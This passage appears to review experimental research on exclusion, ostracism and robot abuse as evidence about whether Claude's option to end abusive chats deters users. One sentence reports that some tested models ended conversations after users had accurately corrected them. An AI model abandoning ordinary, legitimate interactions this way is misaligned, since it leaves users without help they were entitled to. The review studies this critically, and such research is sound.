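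Serdarevic (2016), in the master's thesis *It pays to be nice*, found that partner choice did not make groups more efficient overall, but that cooperative players did better than the others. Players in groups of five each picked a partner, and anyone who failed to find one had to sit out. Serdarevic had measured each player's inclination to cooperate beforehand. In a later article, Serdarevic, Strømland and Tjøtta also found that cooperators outperform free riders when partners choose each other. An exit may therefore protect considerate people without improving anyone else. In another experiment, *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (2016), players could opt out against defectors, and defection persisted alongside cooperation, much as it did in the simulations of leaving.

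People who can leave may also feel less need to retaliate. Barclay and Raihani (2016), in *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas*, predict that people punish bad partners when they are stuck with them and switch when they can find better ones. Arai and colleagues (2022) found that, among 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan, those who thought others could easily find new partners returned favours more and punished less. Some participants were also given a cue that partners could switch within the experiment. They noticed the cue, but their behaviour followed their beliefs about the social world outside the laboratory. Users' habits from ordinary life may likewise affect their behaviour more than a rule about when Claude can end a chat.

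### Expulsion from a group

The clearest improvements come from games in which a group can expel a member. Most of these are *public goods games*, in which each player decides how much to give to a common fund that benefits everyone. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005), six players each received 10 tokens a round, and every token given to the fund paid 0.6 tokens to each of the six. Each token given therefore left the giver 0.4 tokens worse off but paid the group 3.6 in total. If everyone gave everything, each player ended the round with 36 tokens. A player who gave nothing while the other five gave everything ended with 40, and if nobody gave anything, they all kept their 10.

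Ninety-six students played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with expulsion. In the second version, each player could vote after every round to expel one other member, and three votes were enough in a group of five or six. Expelled players received 10 tokens a round until the end but had no share in the fund, so expulsion from a generous group could reduce a player's earnings by up to 26 tokens a round.

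Contributions fell sharply after the first few rounds when groups could not expel anyone, but when they could, the remaining members soon gave over 80% of what they had. The figure was still around 70% when expelled players were counted as giving nothing. The groups expelled 33 of the 96 players, nearly half of them in the first two rounds, so part of the increase certainly came from removing low contributors. Some players also changed their behavior, as those who received votes without being expelled tended to give more in the next round. A warning from Claude before it exits might have a similar effect if the user has as much to lose.

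In another German experiment, with 460 students, some groups of five voted on whether to have an expulsion rule. They voted before each of four sets of five rounds, and anyone expelled came back for the next set. Only 30% of groups adopted the rule at first, but 96% did by the last set. When adopting it cost every member a fifth of their tokens, the share still rose from 4% to 52%. Members gave 76% of their tokens with the free rule and 41% without it. Other groups had no vote and played under whichever rule the computer announced. The expulsion rule worked about as well for them, so its success can't be explained by cooperative groups having chosen it.

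No expulsion vote followed the last round of each set, and contributions in that round dropped to about the level of groups without the rule, even though many of the lowest contributors had already gone. The removal of low contributors therefore can't fully explain the earlier generosity of those who remained, a good part of which apparently depended on the threat of expulsion. Similarly, a chatbot user who is about to close the window anyway has nothing to lose if the system ends the conversation.

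Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, separated the effect of expulsion from that of reputation. Their 216 participants played in groups of four that changed every round. Each player got 10 points a round and could give points to a common fund, which the computer doubled and shared equally among the group. Everyone played six rounds of each of three games. The first was this basic game. In the second, players could also send a note about a member to that person's next group. In the third, the next group could also exclude someone for a round after reading the notes, and the excluded player earned nothing.

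Participants gave an average of 17.5 of their 60 points in the basic game, 29.8 with notes, and 42.9 with notes and exclusion, even counting excluded players as giving nothing. In the first round, before any group had excluded anyone, they gave 4.9, 6.0, and 6.8 points respectively. Each person played the game with exclusion only once, so the increase from 6.0 to 6.8 could not have been a reaction to having been excluded. That increase is deterrence in the strict sense, though most of the first-round increase over the basic game came from the notes.

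Excluded players gave 2.86 points more in the round after they returned than in the round before exclusion, while others raised their contributions by 0.26 over the same period. Some of the excluded players' increase would probably have happened without exclusion, because people who had given unusually little had more room to increase their contributions. In most rounds, the returning players gave about as much as everyone else. In the experiment with 460 students, expelled players also gave more after they returned, but less than the others, and they were more likely to be expelled again.

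Both studies suggest that exclusion can improve the behavior of people who return to a group they care about. Feinberg and colleagues' players also knew that their next partners would see notes about them, whereas a new chat with Claude starts with no record of the user's past behavior.

### When a good alternative is waiting

Shapiro and Stiglitz's model implies that losing a job is no penalty when another is easy to find, and economists have tested this in artificial labour markets. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) found that when no outside party enforces contracts, people form long-term trading relationships and penalise low effort by ending them. Their market had more workers than jobs, and in *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2011) they compared it with one with more jobs than workers.

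The game lasted 15 periods. In each period, firms offered wages, workers accepted or rejected them, and each hired worker chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Higher effort cost the worker more, and the firm had to pay the agreed wage whatever the worker did. In the first market, ten workers competed for seven firms, so at least three workers were always unemployed. In the second, ten firms competed for seven workers. If the model is right, workers in the second market should have shirked.

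| | More workers than jobs | More jobs than workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort (1 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Average wage | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Trades in relationships of six or more periods | 45% | 23% |
| Renewal offers that workers accepted | 98% | 72% |

Long relationships were less common when jobs were plentiful, because workers more often turned down their current firm to join another. (The number of relationships lasting more than one period also fell, but it varied so much between sessions that the drop could be due to chance.) Yet average effort hardly changed.

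Brown and colleagues attribute this mainly to the higher wages, which many workers repaid with more effort. In another version with plentiful jobs, players got new identity numbers every period, so firms could not recognise past workers, including those who had shirked. Effort nevertheless averaged 4.9, well above the minimum of 1. It averaged 6.7 when identities were fixed, so being known to a firm still made workers try harder.

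Workers also still had a reason to keep their jobs, because firms offered their current workers an average of 14.6 points more than they offered publicly to anyone who would take the job. With unemployment, the gap was 23.5 points. The threat of ending a relationship can therefore be effective even when people have good alternatives, if the existing relationship is better than a new one. A new chat with Claude is usually as good as the old one, but a provider could change this by giving accounts with a good record benefits that an exit would put at risk, such as longer memory or higher usage limits.

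It could also hope that users repay good treatment with good behaviour, as many of the workers did. Most may well do so, but those who keep insulting a patient, helpful chatbot have already shown that they don't.

### Leaving too soon

People also use exits when they would do better to stay. In *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015) studied this with 316 participants in Jena, Germany. In each round, both members of a pair chose between a joint project and a solo project, then decided how much effort to put in, from 0 to 10. More effort made success more likely but did not guarantee it. A joint project had a 67% chance of success if both partners put in 5, compared with 48% for a solo project in which one person put in 5. Partners saw whether the joint project had succeeded but never how hard the other had worked, so they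 couldn't tell low effort from bad luck.

The researchers varied how attractive it was to leave. In the condition with the easiest exit, solo workers were credited with 4 extra units of effort for free, which raised their chance of success in this example to 64%. Working together was still slightly better, but both partners chose the joint project in only 30% of cases. Average earnings in this condition were 7.2 units a round, compared with 7.9 when nobody could leave, and someone left alone on the joint project earned only 4.0. Pairs who stayed together earned about 8 whether leaving was easy or impossible, so the option to leave had not made the surviving partnerships any better.

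Most people who left had expected their partner to work hard enough to make staying worthwhile. But when they left, their estimates of the chance that their partner would stay were 20 to 29 percentage points too low, depending on the condition. Gaudeul and colleagues think that many left because they were afraid of being left. People also tended to leave after the joint project had failed, even though the failure might have been nobody's fault.

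When Claude leaves a conversation, it presumably isn't because it fears that the user will leave first. But a model also has to judge a person's intentions from ambiguous signs, and some of the models that Ensign and colleagues tested left after a user had accurately corrected them. In the Jena game, a mistaken exit hurt the partner left behind more than the person who left. When a chatbot leaves by mistake, all the harm falls on the user, who may learn only that the system is unreliable.

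### How chatbot users differ from the players

In nearly all these games, the players have similar stakes, since each can exploit the other and each loses money if exploited or left. A user can't take anything from Claude that plainly resembles money, and Claude can't profit at the user's expense. Inequality between players can matter. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with punishment. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated, and adding punishment brought no further benefit. Leaving may work differently from punishment, but the result counts against assuming that a sanction will improve behaviour more than continued good treatment would.

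The players also knew the rules, because researchers read them the instructions, often tested their understanding, and told them after each round what had happened. Most of Claude's users probably don't know about its exit option, so it can't produce in them the early rise in cooperation that Feinberg and colleagues found.

Most of the games put mainly money at stake, but exclusion can also have a social cost. In Serdarevic's second experiment, members of a Norwegian survey panel played a single round in groups of three, and the lowest contributor was excluded. The social cost of exclusion significantly increased cooperation, regardless of how much money the excluded person stood to lose. If being shut out by a chatbot feels at all similar, an exit option could deter some users even when they can restart with one click, though Serdarevic's participants faced exclusion by other people.

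Players in these games differ from adversarial users most in what they want. No one earned anything for upsetting another player, and researchers did not recruit people who enjoy doing so. The results may therefore apply better to jailbreakers, who want the model to stay and give them something, than to abusive users who would enjoy making it leave.

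## Ostracism experiments: how people react to being shut out

When Claude ends a chat, the user needs a click or two to start another and may lose some context, a loss that is close to zero in the economic models. But people can also mind the exclusion itself. Psychologists call ignoring or excluding someone *ostracism*, and their experiments show fairly consistently that it hurts, even when little else is at stake. The results are much less consistent on whether people behave better or worse afterwards.

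### Cyberball

Many of these experiments use a ball game. *Ostracism* (Williams, 2007) describes the original version, in which a participant waits in a room with two people who secretly work for the researcher. One of the two finds a ball and starts a game. After everyone has had a few throws, the two stop throwing to the participant or looking at them, and keep playing enthusiastically for about four more minutes.

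Cyberball, introduced in 2000, moves the game to a computer. The researcher tells the participant that the study is about mental visualisation and that it doesn't matter who catches the ball. The participant plays an animated game with two or three others, supposedly people on the internet but really part of the program. In the inclusion group, the program throws to the participant as often as to anyone else. In the exclusion group, the participant gets the ball once or twice at the start and then never again. The game usually lasts 30 to 50 throws, and nobody explains the exclusion. Participants then report how they felt while playing.

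Williams argues that exclusion threatens four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control, and *meaningful existence*, the sense of being noticed by others at all. On this account, exclusion hurts at first, more or less regardless of who did it or why. People then think about what happened and try to restore whichever need was threatened most. Those who mainly feel a loss of belonging or self-esteem tend to become more agreeable. Those who mainly feel powerless or invisible may turn provocative or aggressive, since aggression forces others to notice them.

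*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants. On the first measure after the game, excluded players did worse than included ones by an average of 1.36 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical excluded player was worse off than about 91% of the included players. On the last measure, taken about five minutes after the game on average, the gap was still roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. Some studies have found full recovery within ten minutes, but in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, excluded players still reported a worse impact several hours later, even though the researchers had debriefed them by then.

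Most of these figures measure feelings, but the effect of an exit option depends on what users do. Only 14 of the 120 studies began with a measure that concerned other people, such as aggression or helping. Exclusion had a smaller effect in those studies, and the effect depended more on the circumstances.

### When a computer does the excluding

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to find a form of exclusion too trivial to hurt. They convinced some Cyberball players that they were playing with a computer and others that they were playing with people. Exclusion by the computer lowered players' sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence. According to Williams, players who believed they faced a computer were no less distressed than those who believed they faced people. Telling players that the others were only following a script made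 no difference either.

The experiments were small, though, with 62 and 77 participants divided among at least four conditions. Hartgerink and colleagues calculate that the average experiment of this kind, with 110 participants, had only an 8% chance of detecting a typical difference between conditions on the last measure. Zadro and colleagues' results therefore show that exclusion by a computer can hurt, but not that it hurts as much as exclusion by people. The effect seems to have faded quickly. In the standard version of each experiment, the gap between excluded and included players fell between the first and last measures, from 1.63 to 0.19 standard deviations in one experiment and from 1.75 to 0.33 in the other.

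A program can also be too simple to cause distress. Williams reports a study in which he and a colleague removed the human features from a similar game and did not ask players to visualise anything. Exclusion then caused no distress, except in players who imagined that something was choosing to leave them out. Users can easily imagine that Claude is choosing to shut them out, especially when the notice names it, so a neutral notice might hurt less.

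Cyberball players watch the others carry on without them, whereas a user whose chat has closed sees nobody else talking to Claude and can open another chat at once. Williams and colleagues also found that partial exclusion, in which players received a sixth of the throws, distressed people less than total exclusion, so closing one chat may be a mild form of exclusion.

### The social cost and the lost money

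The Norwegian survey experiment in *It pays to be nice* was designed to separate the hurt of being excluded from the loss of money. In groups of three, 1,190 people each divided 1,000 kroner between themselves and a common pool. The pool grew by half, and the two members who remained after an exclusion shared it. In some groups the lowest contributor had to leave, while in others a random draw decided who left. The person who left either lost the 1,000 kroner or kept it. Average contributions, in kroner, were as follows.

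| | Lowest contributor leaves | Random member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 1,000 kroner | 634 | 521 |
| Loses 1,000 kroner | 649 | 506 |

The threat of excluding the lowest contributor raised contributions by 117 kroner, after adjusting for age and sex. The amount of money at stake made no statistically significant difference, so Serdarevic attributes the increase solely to the social consequences of exclusion.

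This goes too far, because people who kept their 1,000 kroner still missed out on the pool. If the two remaining members had each given 634 kroner, each would have ended with 1,317, so exclusion would have cost the third person 317. Contributing more could prevent that loss only in the groups that excluded the lowest contributor. In an earlier experiment that Serdarevic describes, Kerr (1999) removed this loss by paying excluded players the average of what the others earned. They still contributed more than players who faced random exclusion. But Kerr's players could identify one another, which gave them a reputation to protect. Even so, anonymous people filling in a web survey also gave more when the lowest contributor had to leave.

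### Making amends

In one experiment that Williams reviews, participants worked on a group task after the ball game. Excluded women worked harder for the group than when the researchers could see each person's output, apparently to win back favour. Men slacked off in the group task whether excluded or not. In another experiment, excluded Cyberball players were more likely than included ones to agree with a unanimous but wrong majority about what they were seeing.

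The people in that majority had not taken part in the ball game, so the players were accommodating people who had done them no harm. Six further experiments found that excluded people tried to form new bonds and thought better of others if they expected to meet them face to face and did not fear being judged badly. A user whom Claude has cut off might therefore be charming to a rival chatbot, but that would not be evidence that they will treat Claude better.

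Excluded people may also conform while disliking those who shut them out. According to a laboratory guide from JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, they may rate the excluders more negatively yet often try to win their favor. Parents and teachers rely on a similar effect when they give a child a time-out. Williams takes the popularity of time-outs as a sign that they work at least moderately well, but admits the argument is circular.

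### Hitting back

Twenge and colleagues (2001) ran the best-known experiments on aggression after exclusion. In some, participants took a personality test and then received one of several invented forecasts. The researchers told some participants that they would end up alone and others that they would have many accidents, so both groups got bad news but only the first group's was about exclusion. In other experiments, strangers chatted in a group, named the person they would most like to work with, and then learned, falsely, that nobody had chosen them. Williams reports that across all five studies excluded people were harsher or more aggressive, for instance by giving others louder or longer blasts of noise. They did this whether or not the target had insulted them, but not when the target had just praised them.

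*When ostracism leads to aggression* (Warburton, Williams and Cairns, 2006) tested whether a loss of control explains such behaviour. The researchers included people in the ball game or excluded them from it, then exposed everyone to ten blasts of unpleasant noise. Only half of the participants could decide when each blast began. Everyone then chose how much hot sauce a stranger would have to eat, knowing that the stranger disliked it. Excluded people without control over the noise served more than four times as much as any other group. Excluded people with control were no more aggressive than people who had been included.

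The stranger had nothing to do with the ball game, so a user who feels powerless after Claude ends a conversation may insult the next chatbot or the support staff rather than Claude. Geniole, Carre and McCormick (2011) note that aggression after exclusion in the laboratory is usually *reactive* (a response to a perceived provocation) rather than *proactive* (in pursuit of a goal). A user who had not been abusive could become hostile in this way if Claude cut them off by mistake.

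Evidence on the effects of exclusion is mixed. Studies in which participants are told to expect a lonely life typically find no change in mood, and they found that people became less sensitive to pain. A Cyberball experiment found that exclusion made people more sensitive to pain. One explanation is that a forecast of lifelong loneliness has effects like those of depression, while a few minutes of exclusion cause something closer to anxiety. If so, Twenge's experiments in which strangers reject each other are a better guide to reactions to a closed chat than the forecast experiments. Hartgerink and colleagues also found too few studies to analyse helpful and hostile behaviour separately. Among first measures, four concerned helpful behaviour and ten concerned hostile behaviour.

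### People who have earned their exclusion

Cyberball excludes players who have done nothing wrong, whereas an abusive user has usually had several refusals and a warning. Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, studied people whose groups excluded them for selfishness and later took them back. Their 208 participants in Lyon played 20 rounds of a reversed public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every member could take up to 20 units from a common account, but units left there were worth more to the group as a whole. In most groups, two votes were enough to exclude someone.

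Exclusion lasted one round in some groups and three in others, and in a third set the voters chose a length of one to three rounds. After fixed-length exclusions, returning members took 5 to 6 units less than in the round that got them excluded, relative to the change among members who had stayed. Part of that change would probably have happened anyway, as with Feinberg and colleagues' returning players.

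Many people held a grudge when they returned to the group after being excluded. Solda and Villeval counted how often they voted to exclude every other member as soon as they came back. When the length of exclusion was fixed, 43% did so after one round and 27% after three. When the group had chosen the length, only 8% did so after one round, compared with 50% after two and 46% after three. Groups excluded worse offenders for longer, but a marked difference remained after Solda and Villeval adjusted for how much people took. They think returning members judged the others' intentions by what the group could have chosen instead, so one round seemed lenient and three seemed vindictive.

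If chatbot users reason the same way, a short suspension may cause less resentment when they know the provider could have imposed a longer one. Seeing that the penalty fits the offence should also help.

A warning can help too, but requiring one before exclusion may reduce cooperation overall. *Two strikes and you are out!* (Levy, 2019) reports an experiment with 102 students in Sydney. Some groups could exclude a member at once, while others first had to give that member a strike. Players contributed an average of 6.25 of their 10 francs before a strike and 7.33 after it. But contributions were higher overall in groups that could exclude without warning, though the difference was statistically significant only in the first ten of the twenty rounds. Players who had no strike yet could be selfish without immediate risk of exclusion, much like a user who stops short of triggering Claude's last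 resort.

### What a user might do after an exit

Suppose a user insults Claude for an hour, and Claude then warns them, explains why it is leaving, closes the thread and lets them open a new one. The user had a chance to stop, knows what went wrong and can return immediately. Their sense of control is largely intact, so Williams's account gives little reason to expect retaliation and some reason to expect better conduct. But if the thread closes mid-conversation without an explanation and the provider locks the account, the user can do nothing about it, which is closer to the situation of Warburton and colleagues' most aggressive participants.

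An abrupt ending should be worst for people who already expect rejection. Williams cites research on internet chats in which a partner suddenly stopped showing interest. Women who were especially sensitive to rejection judged such partners harshly. Both men and women with this sensitivity had more hostile thoughts when a pleasant conversation ended without explanation.

In the economic models, a lockout deters abuse better than a closed thread, but the ostracism experiments suggest that a lockout is also more likely to anger the user, because it takes away more control. A provider could try a short, announced suspension with a clear way to regain access, but none of these experiments tested one on people who abuse machines.

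Disliking Claude may not protect a user from feeling hurt when it shuts them out. Williams reports that people felt bad about being left out of Cyberball even when each catch cost them 50 cents. Van Beest, Williams and Van Dijk (2011) studied exclusion from a game in which players throw a bomb in *Cyberbomb*, and in earlier work with the same idea, people also minded being left out. In another experiment, some participants believed that they were playing with supporters of the Australian Ku Klux Klan. Exclusion by these players hurt as much as exclusion by people who shared the participants' politics. The study's abstract, reposted by the blog Bakadesuyo (2010), adds that exclusion made participants more negative about the other group only when they already despised it. An exit could similarly make a user who already despises chatbots more negative about them.

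However, these participants had all agreed to play, and presumably none was trying to get thrown out. Someone who sets out to make Claude leave gains control when it does, so they may not react in either of these ways. Walking away is also the easiest response for a chatbot user, but according to Williams, only a handful of studies have let participants do so after being excluded.

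## How people treat machines that can object, punish or withdraw

Most participants in the experiments described so far were dealing with other people, or thought they were. Claude's users know they are talking to a machine, and people are often more willing to take advantage of a machine than a person. Researchers have built robots and chatbots that respond to bad treatment by protesting, expressing anger or shutting down for a while, and have studied how children and adults react. Nearly all were earlier systems with scripted replies, so applying the results to language models takes some guesswork.

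### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People cooperate less with machines than with each other in many economic games. They might do so because they expect a machine to be selfish and want to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to exploit it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations with participants in the United States. Each participant played a single round with either another person or an AI agent, and knew which. The agents cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

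In the trust game, which 403 people played, the first player could either end the game at once, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. 75% of second players shared the points when a human had let them decide, but only 34% did when an AI agent had. Yet second players had expected the agents to cooperate about as often as people (83% and 79%).

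In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) later repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table gives the share of participants who cooperated.

| Country and game | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| United States, trust game (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| United States, prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
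| United States, chicken | 69% | 56% |
| United States, stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Japan, trust game (second player) | 66% | 56% |
| Japan, prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% |

In the stag hunt, unlike the other games, a player who defects against a cooperator earns less than by cooperating, but still more than the partner. Someone who only wanted to beat a machine would defect, but few people did, and the small difference in defection between human and AI partners could be due to chance. The Americans in these games exploited AI agents when doing so earned them more. Their motive resembles a jailbreaker's more than an abusive user's, because a user earns nothing by insulting an AI.

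In Japan, neither difference was statistically significant. People there who had exploited an AI agent also felt more guilt about it, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. If guilt restrains some users and not others, an exit option may have less effect in countries where people feel more guilt. However, the Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and attitudes may have changed since.

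The first player in the trust game can end it, which is a kind of exit option, but the AI agent had already chosen not to do so when the second player made a choice. The results therefore show how people treat a machine that can no longer leave. Karpus and colleagues suggest that mild punishments, such as an angry look from another driver, help keep people cooperative, and that a self-driving car can't give such a look. A chatbot can at least show disapproval by ending a conversation, though the user may not care.

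Not every experiment finds that people treat machines worse than humans. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), researchers told participants that a bot in their group was either a human or an AI. The bot always cooperated, never cooperated or copied the others. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label did not. Under either label, nearly half of participants expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves. However, participants saw only anonymous group totals, whereas a chatbot user deals with one machine directly.

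How people treat a machine also depends on who gains or loses when it does. *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* reports an online experiment with 1,198 people, who returned favours to machines substantially more when they knew a person would receive the machine's earnings. A notice that names only Claude gives users no reason to think their conduct has affected a person.

These games mostly lasted one round, so the machine had no chance to respond. Repeated rounds give it that chance, but may not be enough to get people to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier work in which algorithms learned to draw cooperation from people over many rounds, as long as the people thought they were playing with a human. Cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing with a machine.

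In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or another person. The experiment compares conversation before play with conversation throughout. Partners could argue, and could retaliate if the other player defected, but they couldn't leave. No published game appears to let a language model stop playing with a human partner.

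### Punishment by supposed machines

An exit option is meant to be used rarely, so its effect on most users would depend on the threat of its use. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a rarely used sanction can influence people who think they are dealing with machines.

Nearly 2,000 people played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Whatever they gave to the common fund grew by 60%, and the group shared it equally. Every player was human. Some participants knew this, but the researchers told others that their three partners were machines. Any difference therefore came from what people believed about their partners and how those beliefs affected the group over time.

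When players had no way to respond to one another, those who thought they were playing with machines gave an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens a round than those playing with people. In other groups, players could pay to reward or punish each other. Either option alone raised contributions to supposed machines, but it also raised contributions to people, so the gap remained. With punishment alone, the gap was between 1.0 and 4.2 tokens. It disappeared only in groups where players could both reward and punish.

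Punishment was very rare. Players who thought the others were machines used about 4% of the 240 opportunities to punish that each group had. Contributions still rose, apparently because people wanted to avoid being punished.

People who received two or three rewards in a round from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. People who knew their partners were human did not do this, and the pattern disappeared when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so they offer it as a possible explanation.

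Claude helps almost everyone, polite or not, so its users are in a similar position to players who receive generous rewards. They can test how rude they can be before the help stops. An exit might discourage this even if Claude seldom used it. But the punished players lost money and then had to keep playing with the same group, unlike a user whose chat has closed.

### Shelly

Shelly, a robot tortoise built by Naver Labs in South Korea with researchers from two universities, provides the closest thing to a test of an exit option. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn That Robot Abuse Is a Bad Thing*, five to seven children can play with it at once. Its shell has lights and touch sensors, and its head and four limbs wiggle. If a child hits, kicks or lifts it, Shelly pulls in its head and limbs, turns off its lights and stops responding.

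The researchers told the children beforehand that Shelly would get scared and hide if they abused it. The researchers expected the hiding to work mainly by making Shelly boring for a while. They compared three hiding durations with a version that never hid.

| Time in the shell | What the children did |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | Abused Shelly more, because they enjoyed making it hide |
| 14 seconds | Abused Shelly significantly less than when it never hid |
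| 28 seconds | Got bored and left |

When the exit lasted seven seconds, children's pleasure in causing it (*r* in the deterrence model) evidently outweighed the wait. At 14 seconds, the wait mattered more, and at 28, children found something else to do. In *Designing Shelly, a Robot Capable of Assessing and Restraining Children's Robot Abusing Behaviors*, Ku, Choi and colleagues (2018) therefore recommend an "appropriate operating time" that reduces abuse while keeping children engaged.

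The warning may have restrained some children by itself, since they could learn from it that hitting was wrong or at least unwelcome. But it doesn't easily explain why seven seconds and 14 seconds had opposite effects. IEEE Spectrum gives neither the number of children nor the rates of abuse, so the size of the differences is unclear from its account. The differences are best taken as evidence that the same kind of exit can deter or provoke abuse, depending on how long it lasts.

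When Claude ends a chat, the user sees a reaction and can start a new chat in less than seven seconds. Shelly's short retreat attracted children because it had the same two features, a visible reaction and a very short wait. Shelly's timings don't apply directly, because children with a toy and adults at a keyboard have different ideas of a long wait. Reading a notice is also less fun than watching a tortoise pull in its head. A pause of a few minutes might work better than the present design, although some users would then leave for another chatbot, as the children left Shelly.

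Some of the effect came from the other children. When one child hit Shelly, it hid from everyone, so those who wanted to keep playing complained to the child who had hit it and eventually restrained that child. Children who had met Shelly on an earlier visit told newcomers to pet the robot and not hit it. In an ordinary chat, no one else is there to lose anything or complain when Claude leaves. Only a chatbot that serves a group could reproduce this part of the experiment.

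The other children could also have made the abuse worse. Jason Choi, one of Shelly's makers, told IEEE Spectrum that when one child started to beat the robot, others joined in and enjoyed hitting the shell together. In *Shelly, a Tortoise-Like Robot for One-to-Many Interaction with Children*, Ku and colleagues report that field tests with two prototypes gave evidence that Shelly encouraged group play and restrained abuse. They didn't test whether the children later treated other robots better, although Choi hoped they would.

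### Robots that run away

Choi also said that earlier research had found escaping ineffective, because robots that flee or give verbal warnings make people curious and keep the abuse going. The results of the best-known experiment on escape, which Dražen Brščić and colleagues ran in a shopping centre in Osaka, are more complicated.

IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes a robot called Robovie that patrolled a shopping centre, asked people who blocked its path to step aside, and turned back if they didn't. Groups of children without adults often blocked it on purpose. Some went on to insult, kick and punch it, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle. Turning back didn't prevent this abuse, but the article doesn't compare Robovie with a robot that stayed where it was.

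The researchers then built a statistical model of when abuse occurred. The robot used it to estimate the risk from the length of an encounter, the number of people nearby and their height. If the risk was high, the robot headed for a crowded area or for someone taller than 1.4 metres, who was probably an adult. This reduced the number of abuse cases.

Choi's claim fits a robot that retreats after children have begun to bother it, but it is too broad, because leaving early and moving towards adults worked. The children may not have changed, since the robot gave them fewer opportunities to bother it and put them under more supervision. Shelly's makers wanted to restrain children, whereas Brščić and colleagues only needed to keep children away from the robot.

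Claude's exit is a last resort, so it resembles the late retreat. Escaping early, at the first sign of trouble, would cut off many people who were about to calm down, and Claude has no adults to go to for help.

In interviews with 23 of the children who had abused the robot, 74% called it human-like. About half thought that their behaviour was stressful or painful for it, but this belief had not stopped them. Most of the 23 said they had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed the abuse. If some adult users are similar, telling them that Claude left because the conversation might have distressed it would not deter them and might please them.

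Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, accept that escaping and hiding tend to reduce abuse, but point out that the robot can't do its job while it is doing either. A chatbot that has ended a conversation can't help the user either, so a method that stops the abuse and keeps the conversation going would be better.

### Getting angry, and withdrawing affection

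Nishiwaki and colleagues instead tested a robot that got angry. They invited 23 children aged seven to nine to take six-minute breaks in a room where a robot was driving back and forth. An adult helper showed each child how the robot reacted when someone stood in its way, encouraged the child to try it, then sat in a corner. Each child took four breaks, one with a robot that only asked them politely to move and three with robots that grew angry in different ways. It was the same robot each time, but the researchers changed its hat and name tag to make it seem like four different ones.

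The "furious" robot raised its voice, swung its arm and demanded that the child get out of the way. Children obstructed it 2.9 times on average, compared with 4.7 times for the polite robot. The total time they spent in its way did not differ significantly. Neither measure changed significantly with a "scolding" robot that lectured them or a "quiet" one that looked down and spoke less while still expressing anger.

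The quiet robot is the most relevant here because it partly withdrew from the child. Unlike Shelly's retreat, this took nothing away from the child, because the robot kept patrolling and the child could keep blocking it. That may be why Shelly's retreat worked and this one didn't, although the robots, the children and the behaviour all differed. This explanation would also fit the economic models.

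The experiment gives only weak support for building a chatbot that responds furiously to abuse. The children were obstructing the robot because an adult had invited them to, and a few seem to have found the furious version the most exciting or memorable. Many children also walked closely behind or beside the robot, where it didn't react. This may have been ordinary curiosity, but an abusive user who stays just short of triggering Claude's exit would behave in much the same way.

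Gallego Pérez, Hiraki and colleagues (2019) borrowed methods from parents in *Parent Disciplining Styles to Prevent Children's Misbehaviors toward a Social Robot*. One was *love-withdrawal*, in which a parent responds to bad behaviour by withholding affection. Nishiwaki and colleagues describe it as having shown the potential to counter robot abuse, which is encouraging for exit options but doesn't prove that they work. Love-withdrawal also depends on the child wanting the robot's affection. A person who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for months may want its affection, but someone who opened a chat to shout at it presumably doesn't.

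Withdrawal can also affect people who are watching. Tan, Vazquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, had participants watch another person mistreat a small robot in a laboratory. When the robot briefly shut down in response, participants noticed the verbal mistreatment more and felt more distress than when it reacted emotionally or ignored the abuse. An AI system's exit from a chat might likewise show onlookers that something serious had happened, but chats usually have no onlookers.

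### Insulting Alexa

The best evidence on what stops verbal abuse comes from Amazon's voice assistant. In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) studied members of the public who had chosen to be offensive, whereas many earlier studies had relied on volunteers or on people who rated conversations they had not taken part in.

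Stanford University entered a chatbot in a competition that Amazon ran on its Alexa devices. Anyone who said "let's chat" reached one of the competing bots at random. More than a tenth of conversations with the Stanford bot contained something offensive. From May to August 2020, the researchers ran an experiment in these conversations. When the bot detected one of about 500 common offensive remarks, or a sentence ending in one, it picked a type of scripted reply and used that type for the rest of the conversation.

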